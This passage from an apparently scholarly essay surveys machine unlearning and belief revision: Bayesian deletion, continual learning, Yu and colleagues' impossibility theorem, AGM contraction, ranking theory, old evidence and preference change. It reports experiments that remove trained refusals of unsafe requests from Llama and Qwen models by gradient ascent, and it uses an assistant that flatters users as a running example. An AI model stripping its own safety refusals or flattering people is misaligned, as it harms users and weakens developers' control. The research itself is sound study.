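At $\lambda = 1$ nothing changes, and at $\lambda = 0$ deletion applies everywhere. In one test, the model learned the shape parameter of a gamma distribution from 20 observations and then had to forget the five smallest. The result was close to retraining with $\lambda = 0.001$, but $\lambda = 0$ put much of the probability on values that were far too high.

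Choosing $\lambda$ is therefore risky, and the second remedy mostly avoids having to choose it. It measures the divergence in the opposite direction (the reverse KL) by averaging over draws from the existing approximation. Those draws seldom land in the tails, and the resulting distributions tend to be too wide rather than too narrow.

The difference showed in a classifier of yellow and blue points, from which Nguyen and colleagues erased a group of mostly yellow points. Retraining without them made the model less sure of yellow in that region, but the upper-bound method at $\lambda = 0$ went too far and made it favour blue there, with high probability. The reverse KL did well at the same setting. It also did better than the upper bound on a model of about two million flights, from which they erased 100,000. The divergence from the retrained model was 4,344 before deletion. At $\lambda =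 0$, the upper bound reduced it to 2,630 and the reverse KL to 455.

Their one test on a neural network is much less informative. They erased a random 10,000 of 60,000 pictures of clothing. They treated only the 650 weights of the last layer as uncertain and kept all the others fixed, including in the retrained model used for comparison. Both models therefore kept whatever the earlier layers had learned from the erased pictures. After deletion with the reverse KL, the model agreed with the retrained one on 99.34% of the 10,000 test pictures, but it also agreed with the model before deletion on 99.22%. Deletion therefore changed only 78 predictions, and the resulting model differed from the retrained one on 66 pictures. Random pictures of clothing are largely redundant, so erasing some of them should change the model very little.

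Rawat and colleagues chose to delete data that mattered to the model's predictions. They trained a network with 50 hidden units on 300 points from a noisy sine wave, then deleted the 200 points in the middle, leaving 50 on each side. A model retrained on the remaining 100 points is uncertain about the gap, so deletion should produce the same uncertainty. They tried the variational method and one based on the Laplace approximation, a normal distribution centred on the trained weights. Each method has a setting that balances forgetting against staying near the old posterior.

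Both methods were very sensitive to that setting. Large values left the model almost unchanged, while very small values produced posteriors that gave the deleted points hardly any probability, instead of leaving the model uncertain about them. In one variational run, the predictions drifted away from one of the two groups of points that the model was supposed to keep. Rawat and colleagues assume that the retained data are no longer available, and a developer in that position would have nothing to tune the setting against.

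### Adding and subtracting precision

Continual learning has the same problem in the forward direction. Its aim is to train a network on one task after another without losing the earlier ones. Bayes' rule suggests using the posterior from the old tasks as the prior for the new one. With a normal approximation, this gives a method called elastic weight consolidation, which trains on the new task's loss plus a penalty:

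$$\ell_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta_{\text{old}})^\top H_{\text{old}}\,(\theta - \theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\theta_{\text{old}}$ is the vector of weights after training on the old tasks, and $H_{\text{old}}$ is its precision, which measures how sharply the fit to the old data worsens as each weight moves. Weights that mattered a lot for the old tasks have high precision, so they barely move during training on the new one. In the Bayesian version, the precision after the new task is the old precision plus the curvature of the new loss. To limit memory and computation, elastic weight consolidation stores only one precision per weight and ignores how weights interact.

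Deletion subtracts where continual learning adds. In the Laplace method that Rawat and colleagues tested, the precision after deletion is

$$\Lambda_{\text{new}} = \Lambda_{\text{all}} - H_e(\theta_{\text{new}})$$

where $\Lambda_{\text{all}}$ is the precision before deletion and $H_e$ is the curvature of the erased data's loss, taken at the new weights. For a straight-line fit with normal noise, the curvature is the same everywhere, so subtraction exactly undoes addition. In a neural network it changes from place to place. Suppose a weight has a precision of 5, of which the erased data contributed 2 at the old weights. If the same data have a curvature of 6 at the new weights, subtraction leaves −1. That would mean a negative variance, so the result isn't a probability distribution. In a network with many weights, a single direction with negative precision is enough to invalidate the whole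 covariance matrix.

The last section described the same failure for a data point that had never been in the training set, but an approximate posterior can produce it even when the records are accurate. Rawat and colleagues construct a case with one parameter and a prior proportional to $\exp(-\theta^4 + 1.5\theta^2)$. Two observations contribute the factors $\exp(-(\theta+1)^2)$ and $\exp(-(\theta-1)^2)$, so the exact posterior is proportional to $\exp(-\theta^4 - 0.5\theta^2)$. The Laplace approximation uses only the curvature at the peak, so it drops the $\theta^4$ term and keeps $\exp(-0.5\theta^2)$, which has a precision of 1. Each observation contributed a precision of 2, so dividing either one out leaves a precision of −1 and a curve that rises without limit. In effect, the approximation never included all of the factor being removed. Deletion from the exact posterior would have worked,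 because the $\theta^4$ term makes the curve fall toward zero in both directions.

Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023) tested a richer approximation in *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that many researchers treat as the gold standard for Bayesian networks. A small network had to learn five classification tasks in sequence. After each task, they drew samples from the posterior, fitted a mixture of normal distributions to them, and used that mixture as the prior for the next task.

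The network still forgot the earlier tasks. The same network reached 100% accuracy when trained on all five together, so a good joint posterior existed. Kessler and colleagues attribute the forgetting to the mixture, which lost probability in regions of weight space needed for the next task. Deletion would face a similar problem, because dividing by a likelihood can't recover probability that the approximation has lost.

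Khan (2025), in *Knowledge Adaptation as Posterior Correction*, derives what these approximations leave out. Write $\ell_i$ for the loss on example $i$ and $q_t$ for the approximate posterior after $t$ examples. Within $q_t$, a simpler function $\hat{\ell}_{i|t}$ stands in for each loss. The approximate posterior without example $j$ is then the $q$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_q[-\ell_j] + \mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,q_t] + \sum_{i=0}^{t} \mathbb{E}_q\big[\ell_i - \hat{\ell}_{i|t}\big]$$

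When the loss is a negative log-likelihood, the first two terms are the evidence upper bound again, with $q_t$ in place of the exact posterior. The third term corrects for the difference between each real loss and its stand-in. If the stand-ins are exact, as in linear regression with a full normal posterior, the correction disappears and deletion requires only the erased example. Otherwise the correction also involves every other training example, whereas exact deletion never needs the retained data.

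Khan shows that several existing methods differ mainly in how they treat the correction. Ignoring it gives a single step of gradient ascent on the erased example. Approximating it with curvature gives the influence function, a classical estimate of how a fitted model would change without one observation:

$$\theta_{\setminus j} \approx \theta_t + H_{\setminus j}^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_j(\theta_t)$$

The matrix $H_{\setminus j}$ is the total curvature of the remaining losses, so this method uses information about the retained data, and Khan therefore expects it to be more accurate than plain gradient ascent. The same analysis covers task arithmetic, which merges models by adding up the weight changes from separate fine-tuning runs. Merging this way amounts to multiplying ratios of posteriors while ignoring every correction.

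### Two stages in two orders

In practice, unlearning methods for language models often ignore the corrections, because reprocessing trillions of words of training text takes too much computation. The order of training also affects a model's final state (path dependence), because each update builds on earlier ones. *Machine Unlearning* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) lists the incremental nature and randomness of training among the main obstacles to removing data.

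Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, ask whether a method can succeed without information about that order. They call a method local if it uses only gradients computed on the forget set. The method achieves retrain equivalence if the average squared difference between the model's predictions and those of a retrained model is below a small tolerance.

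Their theorem concerns linear regression in two stages. Each stage fits one dataset, with inputs $X$ and targets $y$, while a penalty of strength $\mu$ keeps the weights near their previous values $\theta_{\text{prev}}$:

$$\|X\theta - y\|^2 + \mu\,\|\theta - \theta_{\text{prev}}\|^2$$

The order of training matters even with a single weight. Suppose the weight starts at 0, the penalty strength is 1, dataset A has one target of 4, and dataset B has one target of 0. Training on A moves the weight to 2, halfway between 0 and 4, and training on B then moves it to 1. In the opposite order, B leaves the weight at 0 and A then moves it to 2.

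Suppose a developer wants both models to forget B. Retraining on A alone would give a weight of 2. Gradient ascent pushes the weight away from B's target, and with a suitable step size it increases the weight by 10% per step. After seven steps, the model that learned A first has gone from 1 to 1.95, very close to the retrained weight. The model that learned B first was already at 2, since training on B had not changed its weight, and the same seven steps take it to 3.9.

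The general result has the same form. Let $\Delta\theta_0$ be the difference between the two models' weights before unlearning and $\Delta\theta_t$ the difference after $t$ steps. Each step adds the gradient of the error on the forget set. When one model's step is subtracted from the other's, the targets in the forget set cancel, which leaves

$$\Delta\theta_t = (I + M)^t\,\Delta\theta_0, \qquad M = \frac{2\eta}{k} X_U^\top X_U$$

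where $X_U$ contains the inputs of the $k$ examples in the forget set, $\eta$ is the step size and $I$ is the identity matrix. In directions that the forget set doesn't touch, the difference between the models stays as it was. In the directions it does touch, the difference grows by a fixed factor at every step, like compound interest.

Yu and colleagues prove that for data from continuous distributions, the initial difference has a component in those growing directions with probability one. On a large enough test set, the gap between the two models' predictions also eventually grows exponentially. Two models that are far apart cannot both be close to the same retrained model, so at least one must fail.

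The growth law would also apply to two models that differed for another reason, such as their random seeds. The theorem therefore combines the fact that training order affects the final weights with the fact that gradient ascent magnifies differences. It guarantees divergence only after enough steps, but practitioners stop early because long runs of gradient ascent ruin a model.

### Refusals at four positions in training

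To find out whether the problem appears early in language models, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five base models from the Llama and Qwen families, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. They trained each one in four stages: following instructions, facts about invented authors, school mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. The first three stages always came in the same order, but refusal training came first, second, third or last, which gave 20 models. They then tried to remove the refusals from each model in three ways, by gradient ascent and by two gentler variants, NPO and SimNPO.

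Without the refusal stage, the other three stages are in the same order in every case, so all four versions of a base model should end up matching the same retrained model.

They didn't end up matching one another. The table shows how far the average log-probability of refusal phrases fell after one pass of gradient ascent over the refusal data, so higher numbers mean more forgetting.

| Base model | Refusals first | Second | Third | Last |
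|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.89 | 5.34 | 6.35 | 0.18 |
| Llama 8B | 14.85 | 7.20 | 8.22 | 2.92 |
| Llama 13B | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 5.33 | 10.08 | 8.14 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.12 | 1.37 | 2.70 | −0.86 |

Yu and colleagues used a smaller unlearning step size for the 13B and 14B models, so those scores are not comparable with the others. Within each row, the model forgot least when it had learned the refusals last. In Qwen 14B, the refusals even became more probable. They call this the recency effect. They report one exception among the fifteen combinations of model and method, although their scores show two, both with SimNPO on Qwen models. The effect does not fit the intuition that the latest change should be the easiest to undo.

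Side effects also depended on the order. For the two largest models, the change in accuracy on mathematics problems differed between orders by 20 percentage points or more. Slower forgetting often came with less damage to other abilities, so some of the variation may reflect a trade-off between forgetting quickly and preserving those abilities. But at a higher learning rate, the version of Qwen 1.5B that had learned refusals last was both the slowest to forget and the most damaged.

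In two of the Llama models, versions that made nearly identical predictions before unlearning still diverged during it. A developer therefore can't work out the relevant history by testing the model's behaviour beforehand.

In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues tested whether unlearning one response also suppresses another with the same meaning. They taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama model three answers to each of 40 unsafe prompts: a refusal and two differently worded agreements to help. They taught the answers in all six possible orders, then used gradient ascent against one of the two agreements. In the two orders where the model had learned the targeted agreement first, both agreements became less probable than the refusal. In the other four, only the targeted agreement became less probable. The result is only suggestive because it comes from one model and 40 prompts, but the difference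 matters to anyone who wants to remove a disposition and not just a phrase.

Yu and colleagues conclude that for a model trained in stages, an unlearning method can have at most two of three properties: working without knowledge of the training history, using only gradients from the forget set, and achieving retrain equivalence. They exclude methods that use the retained data, methods that prepare for deletion during training, and certified methods with greater access to the model or its data. The experiments compare differently ordered models with one another and aren't meant to show which order comes closest to a retrained model. They repeated runs with different random seeds only for the smaller models, because of the compute required.

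### Whether path dependence counts against deletion

A defender of the subtraction model could reply that a trained network isn't an exact posterior, because it depends on the order of the data and an exact posterior doesn't. This would show that networks are poorly suited to deletion, but not that deletion is incoherent.

The one-weight example supports this. Suppose a Bayesian learner's prior has a mean of 0 and a precision of 1, and each observation adds a precision of 1. After seeing A, which has a target of 4, the learner has a mean of 2 and a precision of 2. B, which has a target of 0, then brings the mean to 4/3 and the precision to 3. In the opposite order, the mean also ends at 4/3, because B leaves it at 0 but raises the precision to 2, so A moves the mean less. To delete B, the learner subtracts 1 from the precision and B's contribution of 0 from the product of precision and mean.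 This leaves a precision of 2 and a mean of 2, the same as after seeing only A.

The learner in the theorem differs from the Bayesian learner only in applying the same penalty of 1 at the second stage as at the first, whatever data it has already been trained on. It therefore keeps no record of how much evidence supports its current weight. B confirmed the starting value of 0 when it came first, which increased the Bayesian learner's precision, but the other learner doesn't store precision. The Bayesian deletion is consistent with the theorem because it uses this stored precision, which a method limited to forget-set gradients doesn't have.

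Evidence can also be deleted perfectly from an exact posterior that describes the world badly. Kessler and colleagues describe a learner that estimates a single mean from one group of observations centred on −1 and then an equally large group centred on 1. Exact updating gives an estimate near 0 regardless of the order, which fits neither group. Deleting the second group would still return the estimate to about −1. If the assistant flattered novices but not experts, a learner with a single parameter for flattery could have the same fault, and its deletions would still be exact.

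The reply is sound, but it requires the learner to keep track of precision throughout training. A better deletion method can't make up for information that wasn't recorded during training. Suppose someone supplies the correct precision of 3 to the two path-dependent models and deletes B by the Bayesian formula, which here multiplies the weight by 3/2. The weight of 1 becomes 1.5 and the weight of 2 becomes 3. Both miss the target of 2 because the original weights did not come from Bayesian updating. For a model with eight billion weights, the full precision matrix has more than $10^{19}$ entries, and even that would be exact only if the curvature never changed.

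If the reply is right, deletion should also improve as the approximation to the posterior improves. Some evidence from small models supports this. When Nguyen and colleagues erased 412 of 1,372 banknotes from a classifier with five parameters, deletion worked poorly with normal distributions and well with a more flexible family. The continual-learning experiment with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is less encouraging, because its accurate samples didn't help once the network's posterior had to be stored in a usable form. Nobody seems to have tested the prediction on a disposition in a large language model.

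Path dependence is a more serious problem for the second step of the subtraction model, the claim that a trained network encodes a posterior. If path dependence shows that it doesn't, then "the posterior without the flattering data" describes no state that the network could return to. A developer can still aim for the network that retraining without that data would produce. But that target depends on the training procedure, including the order of the remaining stages, and is harder to specify when the learner generates some of its own training data, as in reinforcement learning.

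## Giving up a belief in belief revision theory

In deletion, the reasoner picks out some examples, removes their effect, and accepts whatever conclusion the remaining examples support. A developer who wants a model to stop flattering people usually starts instead with a conclusion to remove, and has no list of the examples behind it.

In the fifteen-conversation example, deleting all ten instances of praise took the log-odds of flattery from 3 to −7. Deleting only one leaves 2, so the reasoner still thinks flattery 80% probable. Deleting three leaves 0, so the reasoner thinks flattery as likely as not. Asking the reasoner simply to stop believing in the flattery means asking for log-odds close to 0. Deleting any three of the ten instances would achieve this, although the choice could affect other beliefs, such as which users the assistant praises.

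Requests of this second kind call for contraction, the operation that belief revision theory studies.

### Contraction in the AGM model

Most work in the field builds on the AGM model, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), it grew partly out of attempts to formalise changes in legal codes. The model represents a reasoner's beliefs as a set of sentences $K$, without probabilities. It assumes that $K$ is logically closed, meaning that it contains everything that follows from its members. Since nobody can work out everything that follows from their beliefs, the philosopher Isaac Levi interpreted $K$ as what a person is committed to believing.

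Contraction by a sentence $p$, written $K \div p$, removes $p$ from the set $K$ and adds nothing. Other sentences in $K$ may still imply $p$ after it is deleted, so AGM theory uses the remainders, which are the largest subsets of $K$ that don't imply $p$. Adding any other member of $K$ to a remainder would make it imply $p$.

Suppose a reasoner believes $A$, that the assistant flatters novices, and $B$, that it flatters experts, along with everything that follows from them. The reasoner now has to give up $A$. One remainder keeps $B$, and the other keeps "$A$ if and only if $B$", which follows from the original beliefs. No remainder can keep both, because together they imply $A$.

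A selection function chooses the best remainders, and the contracted set contains whatever the chosen ones have in common. The reasoner may keep $B$, and so still expect the assistant to flatter experts. It may instead keep "$A$ if and only if $B$", in which case learning whether the assistant flatters novices would settle whether it flatters experts. If both remainders are equally good, the reasoner keeps only what they share, which is "if $A$ then $B$", and then only learning that the assistant does flatter novices would settle the question about experts. All three results satisfy the basic AGM postulates, so the instruction to give up $A$ doesn't determine what else the reasoner should give up.

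Gärdenfors proposed making the choice by entrenchment, an ordering of beliefs by their value in inquiry. Laws of nature, for example, should usually outlast single facts. In *Ranking Theory*, Huber describes the ordering as how reluctant the reasoner is to give up each belief. Unless $p$ is a logical truth, which nobody can give up, a belief $q$ survives contraction by $p$ only if the reasoner holds "$p$ or $q$" more firmly than $p$. In the example, $B$ survives if the reasoner is more confident that the assistant flatters at least one of the two groups than that it flatters novices. That would be reasonable if the belief about experts had some independent support.

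Contraction also has a close relation to contrary evidence. If $K * \neg p$ is the set of beliefs the reasoner would hold after becoming convinced that $p$ is false, then

$$K \div p = K \cap (K * \neg p)$$

This equation is the Harper identity. To stop believing that the assistant flatters novices, the reasoner works out what they would believe if they were convinced that it does not, and keeps only the old beliefs that would survive. A developer who trains a model against flattery until it holds the opposite view has, at best, produced $K * \neg p$. To get from there to contraction, the developer also needs the original beliefs for comparison.

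### Recovery and Cleopatra's children

AGM contraction is also supposed to be economical. The recovery postulate expresses this by requiring that a reasoner who gives up $p$ and then accepts it again gets back everything they had before:

$$K \subseteq (K \div p) + p$$

The plus sign means adding a sentence and drawing all the consequences. Recovery seems right for someone who stops believing they have a dollar in their pocket and then finds it there.

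The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case where recovery seems wrong. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then explains that the book is a novel, so the reader gives up the belief that Cleopatra had a child, and with it the beliefs about the son and the daughter. Later a reliable source reports that she did have a child. The reader should now believe only that she had a child, but recovery also brings back the beliefs about the son and the daughter.

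The problem arises because the belief set is logically closed. While the reader trusted the novel, the set included the sentence "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son and a daughter". That sentence doesn't imply that she had a child, and contraction never has to remove it. It therefore stays in the set, and when the reader learns from the reliable source that she had a child, the reader concludes again that she had a son and a daughter.

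The general reason is clear if we picture a belief set as the possibilities it leaves open. Contraction by $p$ opens some possibilities in which $p$ is false and closes none. Accepting $p$ again closes every possibility in which $p$ is false, including the new ones, so the reasoner returns to exactly their original beliefs. If a model's flattery worked this way, a developer could remove it and then see all of it return as soon as the model learned that it should flatter somebody.

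Attempts to avoid recovery within closed sets have had side effects. Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied a stricter operation called severe withdrawal, which keeps a belief only if it is more entrenched than the one to be removed. Suppose a scholar believes that her car is outside, and believes at least as firmly that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. If she gives up the belief about Shakespeare, she must also give up the one about her car. According to the encyclopedia entry, finding a plausible contraction for closed sets without recovery is still an open problem.

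### Belief bases

The other option is to stop treating all the sentences alike. A belief base contains only the beliefs that a reasoner holds independently of other beliefs. Everything else is derived from the base and disappears when the base no longer supports it.

The novel reader's base has two entries, that Cleopatra had a son and that she had a daughter. Each implies that she had a child, so both have to go. The conditional that caused the trouble was only a consequence of these entries, so it goes too. When the reliable source reports that Cleopatra had a child, the new base contains only that entry. The report does not restore the earlier entries, so recovery fails, as it should here.

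Two people can have the same beliefs but different bases. In an example from the encyclopedia, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe's base contains those two beliefs, while Bob's contains the first and the belief that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party opposes the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob expects her to vote against it. No question about the party's position or Smith's vote would have revealed the difference beforehand.

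A base still doesn't always determine what to remove. One method is to find the kernels, the minimal sets of entries that imply the unwanted conclusion, and remove at least one entry from each. Suppose a base contains "the assistant flatters novices" and "the assistant flatters experts". Each entry is a kernel for the conclusion that the assistant flatters somebody, so giving up that conclusion means removing both. The conclusion that it flatters both groups has one kernel, which contains both entries. Removing either entry is enough, and the base gives no reason to prefer one.

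The training set is the closest thing a language model has to a belief base. But training examples usually make a disposition more or less probable rather than imply it, so there may be no small set of examples whose removal is just enough to eliminate the disposition.

### Ranking functions

AGM contraction is also hard to repeat, because it gives the beliefs that remain after one contraction but no new entrenchment ordering for the next. Wolfgang Spohn's ranking theory supplies the missing information by putting numbers on disbelief. *Measuring Ranks via the Complete Laws of Iterated Contraction* (Spohn, 2007) gives each proposition a rank $\kappa$. Rank 0 means that the reasoner does not disbelieve the proposition, and higher ranks mean firmer disbelief. A proposition has the rank of the least disbelieved possibility in which it is true, and a reasoner believes $A$ when $\neg A$ has a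 rank above 0.

Ranks behave much like negative logarithms of probabilities, so conditional ranks come from subtraction: $\kappa(B \mid A) = \kappa(A \wedge B) - \kappa(A)$. New information about $A$ changes the ranks by a rule that Spohn modelled on Jeffrey conditioning, called $A \to x$ conditionalisation:

$$\kappa_{A \to x}(B) = \min\{\kappa(B \mid A),\; \kappa(B \mid \neg A) + x\}$$

The rule gives $A$ a rank of 0 and $\neg A$ a rank of $x$, and keeps the differences in rank within each side the same. The larger $x$ is, the more firmly the reasoner believes $A$. With $x = 0$, the reasoner believes neither $A$ nor $\neg A$, so setting $x$ to 0 is contraction for someone who believed $A$. A reasoner can come to believe $A$ in many ways, one for every positive $x$, but a given set of ranks allows only one contraction of $A$. Each single contraction satisfies the AGM postulates, including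 recovery.

Repeated contraction can depend on the order. Suppose the reasoner again believes that the assistant flatters novices ($A$) and experts ($B$), and would be most surprised to find that it flatters only novices:

| | $A$ and $B$ | $A$, not $B$ | $B$, not $A$ | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial ranks | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| After contraction by $A$, then $B$ | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| After contraction by $B$, then $A$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

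Initially $\neg A$ has rank 1, so contraction by $A$ lowers the two columns without $A$ by 1. The possibility that the assistant flatters neither group now has rank 0, so the reasoner no longer believes $B$ either. Contraction by $B$ therefore changes nothing. The only possibility the reasoner still disbelieves is $A$ without $B$, so the reasoner still believes "if $A$ then $B$".

In the opposite order, contraction by $B$ lowers the two columns without $B$ by 1. The possibility of neither again drops to 0, so the second contraction changes nothing. But both mixed possibilities now have a rank of 1, so the reasoner still believes "$A$ if and only if $B$". If they now learn that the assistant flatters experts, they will conclude that it flatters novices too, which they would not conclude after the first order.

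Spohn proves exactly when two contractions lead to different beliefs. The reasoner must believe both $A$ and $B$, and the two beliefs must support each other, which in ranks means

$$\kappa(\neg B \mid \neg A) < \kappa(\neg B \mid A)$$

A further condition is that $\kappa(B \mid \neg A) = 0$ or $\kappa(A \mid \neg B) = 0$, meaning that supposing at least one of the beliefs false would not lead the reasoner to reject the other. The example meets this condition, since supposing $A$ false leaves $B$ an open question. Beliefs that don't support each other can be given up in either order with the same result. For example, if the initial ranks had been 0, 1, 1 and 2, both orders would have ended with 0 in every column.

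Deleting evidence from an exact posterior never has this problem, because each deletion subtracts a fixed amount. Contraction instead lowers $\neg A$ by however much it takes to reach 0, and that amount depends on what came before. A reasoner could always lower $\neg A$ by 1 and $\neg B$ by 1, and the order would then make no difference. Each reduction would be the right size on its own, but together they would take the reasoner past suspended judgement to the opposite belief, that the assistant flatters neither group.

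Spohn defends the precision of ranks by arguing that they affect repeated contraction. Two reasoners with exactly the same beliefs but different ranks can end up with different beliefs after the same sequence of contractions. If the set of possibilities is rich enough, the beliefs that remain after each possible sequence determine all the ranks, up to the choice of unit.

### The problem of old evidence

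Philosophers of science have wanted to remove beliefs for a different reason. They do not doubt the belief, but want to know how much it supports something else. Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, raised the problem with the case of Mercury, whose closest point to the sun shifts slightly faster than Newtonian theory predicted. Astronomers had known this for more than half a century when Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity explained it. Physicists found the argument very powerful. But if $e$ is the anomaly and $T$ is the theory, then $P(e)$ was already 1, and Bayes' rule gives

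$$P(T \mid e) = \frac{P(T)\,P(e \mid T)}{P(e)} = P(T)$$

Evidence that everyone already knows seems unable to support a new theory at all.

Colin Howson's solution was to subtract the known fact from the background knowledge and ask how much learning that fact would then raise the theory's probability. In *The 'old evidence' problem* (1991), he defended this approach and argued that the objections to it were easy to dissolve. The approach works well for coins, because someone who has seen two heads and a tail can still calculate how probable that result was before the tosses.

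Glymour had already doubted that the idea would work for Mercury. Urbain Le Verrier calculated the anomaly in the middle of the nineteenth century, and Simon Newcomb obtained a substantially higher value around 1890. A mathematical error remained possible until 1912, when Eric Doolittle ruled it out using a different method. Confidence grew gradually, so there is no single earlier probability to go back to. The choice of probability matters because, if general relativity implies the anomaly, learning of it multiplies the theory's probability by $1/P(e)$, where $P(e)$ is the probability the physicist would otherwise have given the anomaly. The theory's probability doubles if $P(e)$ is 50% and increases twentyfold if it is 5%.

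Lowering $P(e)$ without changing anything else can also make the probabilities incoherent. Glymour describes a repair that uses Jeffrey's rule to lower $P(e)$ to its historical value and then updates on $e$ again. But a reasoner who is already certain of $e$ no longer has the conditional probabilities that the rule needs.

Sprenger (2015), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, explains Charles Chihara's objection that removing $e$ alone from the background knowledge won't work if that knowledge is logically closed, because other sentences will still imply $e$. This is AGM's problem of choosing between remainders. For example, physicists also believed "the anomaly is real or Newcomb made a mistake", and whether that sentence should stay depends on why they believed it. Sprenger concludes that the counterfactual probabilities are so indefinite that we can hardly tell whether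 the support for the theory is strong, weak or absent.

Howson eventually gave up the proposal. Howson (2017) concedes in *Putting on the Garber Style?* that some evidence is too entangled with other knowledge to extract cleanly. Howson also came to think the move incoherent if probabilities are a person's actual degrees of belief, because that person must give probability 1 to what they now believe. Howson instead adopted an objective kind of probability, which measures how strongly specified information supports a hypothesis. The anomaly then counts as known only if someone includes it in that information.

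Sprenger keeps the counterfactual approach but drops the attempt to reconstruct anyone's actual past beliefs. The probabilities are those of an imagined scientist who understands the theories well but lacks some of the data and does not see every logical consequence. Sprenger proves that, under three conditions, such a scientist becomes more confident in the theory on learning that it implies the evidence. Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, object that more than one set of probabilities fits this description. Cosmologists who understand the same theories and data still disagree about how probable dark matter is.

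Sprenger's result also does not match the history it should explain. Physicists in 1915 already knew about the anomaly, and the puzzle is why Einstein's derivation still raised their confidence in general relativity. Sprenger's theorem is about someone who does not yet know about the anomaly. For that person, ordinary updating on the anomaly already supports general relativity, so the puzzle never arises. The theorem may show why the derivation ought to count in the theory's favour, but it does not describe how the physicists' beliefs changed.

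### What a learner must store

Whether a known fact supports a theory can depend on when the reasoner learned it. Eells's *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* gives an example in which a theory's probability is initially 50%, 70% given $E$, 90% given $F$, and 80% given both. Learning $E$ first raises the probability from 50% to 70%, but learning it after $F$ lowers the probability from 90% to 80%. Someone who remembers only the final 80% can't tell how removing $E$ should change it.

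Eells credits Skyrms with a test that doesn't depend on the order of the evidence. The reasoner keeps Skyrms's diary, with its prior and list of evidence, and compares the result of the whole list with the result of leaving one item out. Without $E$ the probability is 90%, and without $F$ it is 70%, so given the other item, $E$ counts against the theory and $F$ counts for it. Nobody needs to have held the initial probabilities, so a physicist could choose some for Mercury and get a definite answer, though one relative to that choice.

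This record is enough for deletion, but not for contraction. In the example, the learner can bring the theory down to 50% only by deleting every item on the list, but it can follow an instruction to be less confident of the theory by deleting any of several items or combinations of items. For a single contraction, the learner also needs an ordering of what to keep. For a series of contractions, it needs ranks and a fixed order for carrying out the contractions. When a developer asks for a model that doesn't flatter people and can't name the examples responsible for the flattery, someone still has to decide whether the model should go on believing that praise pleases people.

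## Whether preferences change the way beliefs do

Deletion and contraction operate on beliefs, whereas a value has to guide choice. Decision theory describes an agent by its beliefs and preferences, so it is a natural framework for asking whether the same operations work for values. Preferences often change because beliefs about consequences change, and deleting the evidence for those beliefs can then reverse the change. Other preferences seem to change without any new evidence, and it is much less clear what deletion could do about those.

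### Instrumental and basic preferences

A diner wants to eat a plate of sushi, then learns that the fish is old and no longer wants it. Lang and van der Torre point out in *From Belief Change to Preference Change* that the diner's ranking of complete outcomes stays the same: eating fresh sushi is best, then eating nothing, then eating old sushi. The preference for eating was instrumental, because it depended on a belief about the outcome.

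Suppose fresh sushi is worth 10 to the diner, old sushi −20 and eating nothing 0. With a 90% chance that the fish is fresh, eating has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. A waiter then gives a warning that is 27 times as probable if the fish is old. The odds go from 9:1 for fresh to 3:1 for old, and the expected value falls to −12.5. If the warning turns out to concern another table, dividing out its likelihood restores the 90% and the preference for eating, while the values 10, −20 and 0 stay the same throughout.

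Lang and van der Torre contrast this with someone who tires of a favourite brand of mustard and starts to prefer another. This is a change in a basic preference, one that does not rest on beliefs about what the preferred thing leads to. A year of identical breakfasts may have caused the change, but if the eater learned nothing new from them about either brand, there is no likelihood to divide out.

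Evidence can also trigger a change in a basic preference without supporting that change. *Preference Change* (Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, 2015) describes a smoker who enjoys cigarettes but also wants to be healthy and free of her friends' nagging, and believes she can't have both. She quits while still craving cigarettes. After some months the craving has become an aversion, although her beliefs haven't changed. Suppose she then learns that the health warnings were false, and her friends stop nagging. Deleting the warnings removes her instrumental reason to avoid cigarettes, but she still dislikes smoking. If she had never heard the warnings, she would probably still enjoy smoking, so deleting the evidence doesn't give her the preferences she would have had without it.

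Some economists deny that basic preferences ever change. According to an introductory book also called *Preference Change*, George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable, universal tastes can explain even addiction and fashion. On this view, people who wore shoulder pads in the 1980s wanted social distinction and still want it, but different clothes now confer it. If every change of taste were a change of information like this one, deleting evidence could in principle reverse them all. The book replies that a change in basic preferences is a more plausible explanation of heroin addiction, because heroin acts directly on the nervous system, where preferences presumably reside. Explaining behavior with fixed tastes can also require assumptions about beliefs that are as ad hoc as the taste changes they replace.

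### Preference kinematics

*The kinematics of belief and desire* (Bradley, 2007) extends Jeffrey conditioning, the rule for updating beliefs on uncertain evidence, to preferences. It starts from Jeffrey's decision theory, which gives every proposition $X$ a probability $p(X)$ and a desirability $v(X)$. Desirability measures how welcome it would be to learn that $X$ is true. It is the average desirability of the ways $X$ could be true, weighted by their probabilities given $X$. A logical truth $T$ is never news, so theorists usually set its desirability to 0.

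Suppose an experience changes the agent's attitudes to some mutually exclusive possibilities $A_1, \dots, A_n$, which between them cover every case. The new probabilities $q$ follow Jeffrey's rule, and the new desirabilities $w$ are

$$w(X) = \sum_i \big[v(XA_i) + w(A_i) - v(A_i)\big]\,q(A_i \mid X)$$

where $XA_i$ means that both are true. The formula takes the desirability of $X$ together with each possibility, adjusts it by however much the desirability of that possibility has changed, and averages the results. Bradley calls this rule, together with Jeffrey's, generalised conditioning.

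The rules are correct when conditional attitudes stay fixed. The desirability of $X$ on the supposition that $A$ is true is

$$v(X \mid A) = v(XA) - v(A) + v(T)$$

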